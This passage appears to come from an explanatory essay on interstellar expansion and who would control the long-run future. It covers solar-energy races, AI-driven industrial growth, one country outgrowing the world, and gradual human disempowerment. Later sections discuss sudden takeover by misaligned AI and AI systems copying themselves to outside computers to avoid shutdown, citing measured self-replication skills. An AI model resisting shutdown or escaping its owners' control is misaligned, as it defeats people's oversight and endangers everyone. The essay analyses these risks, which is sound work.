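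Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact, though this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each region. It would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the machines would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It would also delay launches until people had thought carefully about what the rules should be, because it might be impossible to impose a nightwatchman later on settlers who left without one.

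## Whether control would be lost before any probe is launched

Every scheme for governing distant settlers assumes that people will still make the decisions on Earth when the first probe is ready. Several writers expect the contest for control of the long-run future to end before then. If they are right, whoever wins on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system will decide what the probes are for.

Jordan Stone, whose case against interstellar travel appears above, divides this contest into three stages:

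- On Earth, one group could win by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines.
- In the solar system, one group could win by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun.
- In the galaxy, one group could win by reaching most other stars before anyone else.

Each stage begins only if nobody has won the one before. Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the long-term future will be decided on Earth, 30 per cent in the solar system and almost none beyond it. He gives the galaxy little weight because he expects several powers to compete there, making it hard for any to dominate. But a great deal could still be decided there, because a power that can defend its own stars does not need to rule the whole galaxy to lock in its goals among them.

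Stone thinks an ambitious group would do better to capture the Sun's energy first than to rush to another star. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a swarm of collectors that caught one thousandth of it would receive about two million times as much as the Earth does. The swarm's owner could launch probes to thousands of stars and might stop anyone else from leaving. For example, if a rival's spacecraft relied on a laser near the Sun to slow it down at Alpha Centauri, the owner could block the beam and the craft would fly past. Founders who hoped to launch before anyone could object would therefore have to leave before someone else controlled the Sun.

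A small lead could grow quickly. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of a swarm built from Mercury, miners extract 99 per cent of the material in the last four of 31 years. Stone estimates that a company's first collectors could multiply about 80-fold in four years. If the company had started with $500 million, a competitor who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. He puts the chance that someone could disguise the early work as asteroid mining at about 20 per cent. One reader doubted even that, arguing that the technology is so far from existing that it would take a research programme larger than Apollo to develop, which would be very hard to hide.

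### Growth on Earth before growth in space

Another reader objected that the race would start on Earth. Anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and every country with the technology would expand its economy as fast as it could. Nobody would choose to wait, because a year's delay might be decisive. Stone answered that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by investing heavily in space while others concentrated on Earth. He conceded that much better AI on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm.

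The objection seems right that any loss of control would come before the first probe is launched, since nearly all factories, power stations and skilled workers are on Earth. That also makes a mining company with a secret lead less likely to win, and a country with a large economy and the best AI more likely to.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated how fast such an economy could grow. It used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and a method von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. In effect, the calculation treats the whole economy as one replicator. The economy's mines, chip factories, power stations and robots together make nearly everything they need, so it comes much closer to closure than a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon could.

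Binder found that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output in about a year, or in less than two years with construction delays. To double in a year, it would have to double its stock of equipment while replacing whatever wore out. Today's economy takes decades to double because extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. If half of output went to consumers instead of new machinery, doubling would take 20 months.

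Growth would be slower at first, because few robots exist to build more. Electricity generation, for instance, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder's calculation assumes AGI but no other new technology, and he argues that growth would be delayed only a little if there were a few jobs that machines could not do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

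Other estimates vary enormously. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months per doubling if producers can choose faster methods. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, along with manufacturing that places individual atoms. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder's figure is the best grounded of the fast estimates because it is based on what real industries buy and own. But it describes the speed the machinery would allow, and owners, voters and regulators might choose to go slower.

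### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If two otherwise equal countries both doubled their output every year, the one with a two-year head start would keep producing four times as much as the other. The leader's share of world output would keep rising only if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that they might. Once machines can do all the work, an economy can turn extra output into extra workers, who produce still more output and better technology. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. The essay represents this with the equation

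Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. Suppose that a leading country starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40 per cent. If k is 0.001, the leader at first grows at 6 per cent a year and the others at 4 per cent.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
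|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the equation predicts infinite output for the leader, so it must stop being accurate before then. The leader could still have become dominant by that time, without attacking anyone.

Trade makes this harder. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like a single large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same comparison and says that the government is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. An alliance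 could also hold more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies already do.

A leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the best objection. American companies would want to sell their AI's services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer. Forethought thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. An alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind, or a small group that had seized power in a coup, would be most likely to make that effort.

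A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong thought secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know them. This reader expected that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Other countries would have strong reasons to do both, however, and Forethought deliberately leaves war out of its analysis.

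A country with a temporary economic lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. If technology eventually stopped improving, poorer countries would catch up with the leader's technology. But by then a leader with 90 per cent of world output might have claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, and catching up would not give the others any of it. The leader might take nearly everything if being first brought a large enough advantage. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That capacity would matter most at first, while all the machinery still had to come from Earth.

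A single company would have a much harder task. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, overtaking everyone else would take almost nine years, and the company would probably lose its monopoly long before then. Forethought first thought monthly doubling unlikely but later judged it more plausible, because AI that had already improved itself rapidly might design much better machines.

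### When institutions no longer need people

A country could win this race while most of its people lost control of their government. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore their people, and Binder fears that full automation would put every government in that position.

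Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Workers can strike, for example, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI systems become cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, institutions that use them will tend to displace those that don't, and this hold will weaken in several places at once:

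- In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in business decisions, so production depends less on what they want.
- In culture, AI systems make most of what people read and watch, and many people may turn to them for companionship too.
- In government, AI systems run the administration, while elections and officials have less and less effect on what it does.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, an automated company can use its wealth to influence the law, and people surrounded by AI-made culture may come to favour handing more decisions to machines. None of this requires a machine to seek power or deceive anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the loss of control. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

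People could start to lose control while they still appeared to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams won business because they were more efficient, but their work reflected human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture would already be moving away from what people wanted.

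*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous. A parliament that left every decision to AI systems but could still replace them would not be permanently disempowered, whereas one that could only approve what the systems proposed might be.

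The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who saw their influence shrinking would form movements, change the law and fight over how to use AI. Serious conflict might begin before the most advanced systems arrived, because people act on what they expect. This makes a smooth decline in human influence less likely, but resistance would have to succeed while people still had something to withhold. A country that kept its workers would also fall behind neighbours that replaced theirs, a point Binder makes about any attempt to ban the robots.

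Other critics think people could stay in control by owning the machines. AI systems that competed for work might earn only enough to pay for the computers they ran on, leaving the profits to human investors. Governments could tax those profits to support everyone else, and honest AI advisers could warn people who were about to give away too much control. On this view, humans would lose control only if the systems were misaligned, and otherwise the main danger is that a few people would take power from the rest.

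Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Pensioners who lose their pensions, unlike workers who lose their savings, cannot earn more. Formal authority can also outlast real power, as in Britain, where the government still collects taxes in the king's name but gives him no say in how it spends them. The critics answer that British kings did not lose their power slowly and peacefully, since Parliament had Charles I executed and later replaced James II. That history suggests that powerful people would notice and resist a threat to their position, but this is less reassuring for people without power.

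### Sudden takeover, and software that copies itself

The more familiar fear is that misaligned AI systems would seize power quickly, by outwitting people or acting together against them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single defining event. A takeover needs at least one system that seeks power, so making AI systems reliably obedient would prevent it. Gradual loss of control could happen even if every system obeyed its owner. It would give people more time to respond, but there might never be an obvious moment to act.

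A gradual loss of control could be followed by a sudden takeover. A society that had let AI systems run its factories, army and administration would have little left to resist with if some of them later proved disloyal. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that escaping a sudden takeover would not remove the danger of losing control gradually.

An AI system might copy itself to computers its owners did not control to avoid being switched off, which would make it a software replicator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured some of the skills this would require. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in the two years to 2025. The institute still judged the systems unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Escape would also require completing several tasks in a row, which is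 harder than doing well on each separately. If it took six independent steps and a system had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time.

Those results are already somewhat dated. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI systems had become so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That skill would make it easier for a system to get into other people's computers, but it does not show that the system could keep copies of itself running there for long.

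Copying software is much easier than building a machine from raw material. A program that copies itself needs only a computer with enough memory and processing power, and people have already built the computers, power stations and networks. A probe that lands on an asteroid has to achieve closure, which means producing everything it needs to copy itself, starting with rock. Software could spread to every suitable computer on Earth and still be unable to build another computer. The institute's results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether self-replicating probes are feasible.

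They are more relevant to who would be in charge when the probes were ready. In an automated economy like the one Binder describes, software that escaped its owners' control might take over factories that could build more computers, robots and eventually spacecraft. The software would not have to solve the problem of closure, because people would already have solved it.

### Who would choose the probes' goals

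The way in which people lost control on Earth would determine who chose the probes' goals, and how much could still change after launch.

| What happens before launch | Who chooses the probes' goals | What would still matter in space |
|---|---|---|
| One country or company outgrows the rest | Its rulers or owners | Whether the copies keep those goals |
| One group takes control of the Sun's energy | The owners of the swarm | Whether the copies keep those goals, and whether anyone else has already left |
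| Institutions gradually stop serving people | AI-run institutions, perhaps with human approval | Copying errors, differences in speed and the strength of defence |
| One misaligned AI system takes over | That system | Whether its copies stay loyal to it |
| Nobody wins | Many separate founders | Copying errors, differences in speed and the strength of defence |

If one country or company won, the probes would probably belong to a single lineage, and there would be little selection between lineages unless the winner's rulers turned against each other. The main danger would be that whatever those rulers wanted became locked in. A misaligned AI system that took over would face a problem much like the one its makers had failed to solve, since it would have to build machines that kept its goals when it could no longer correct those machines. If it failed, its probes' goals would drift, but there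 is no reason to expect them to drift towards anything people wanted.

Gradual disempowerment is the most likely of these routes to lead to the race that Hanson describes, because many institutions, each shaped by competition on Earth, might survive it and launch their own probes. By then, selection of the kind Hendrycks expects among AI systems might already have favoured institutions that put growth before everything else. The lineages would then differ less at launch, and fewer of them would be humane.

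Even if people had already lost control on Earth, the launch could make an important difference. A dictatorship might fall after 20 years, and people who had left too many decisions to machines might take some of them back. Neither change would affect probes that had already left with orders to ignore messages.
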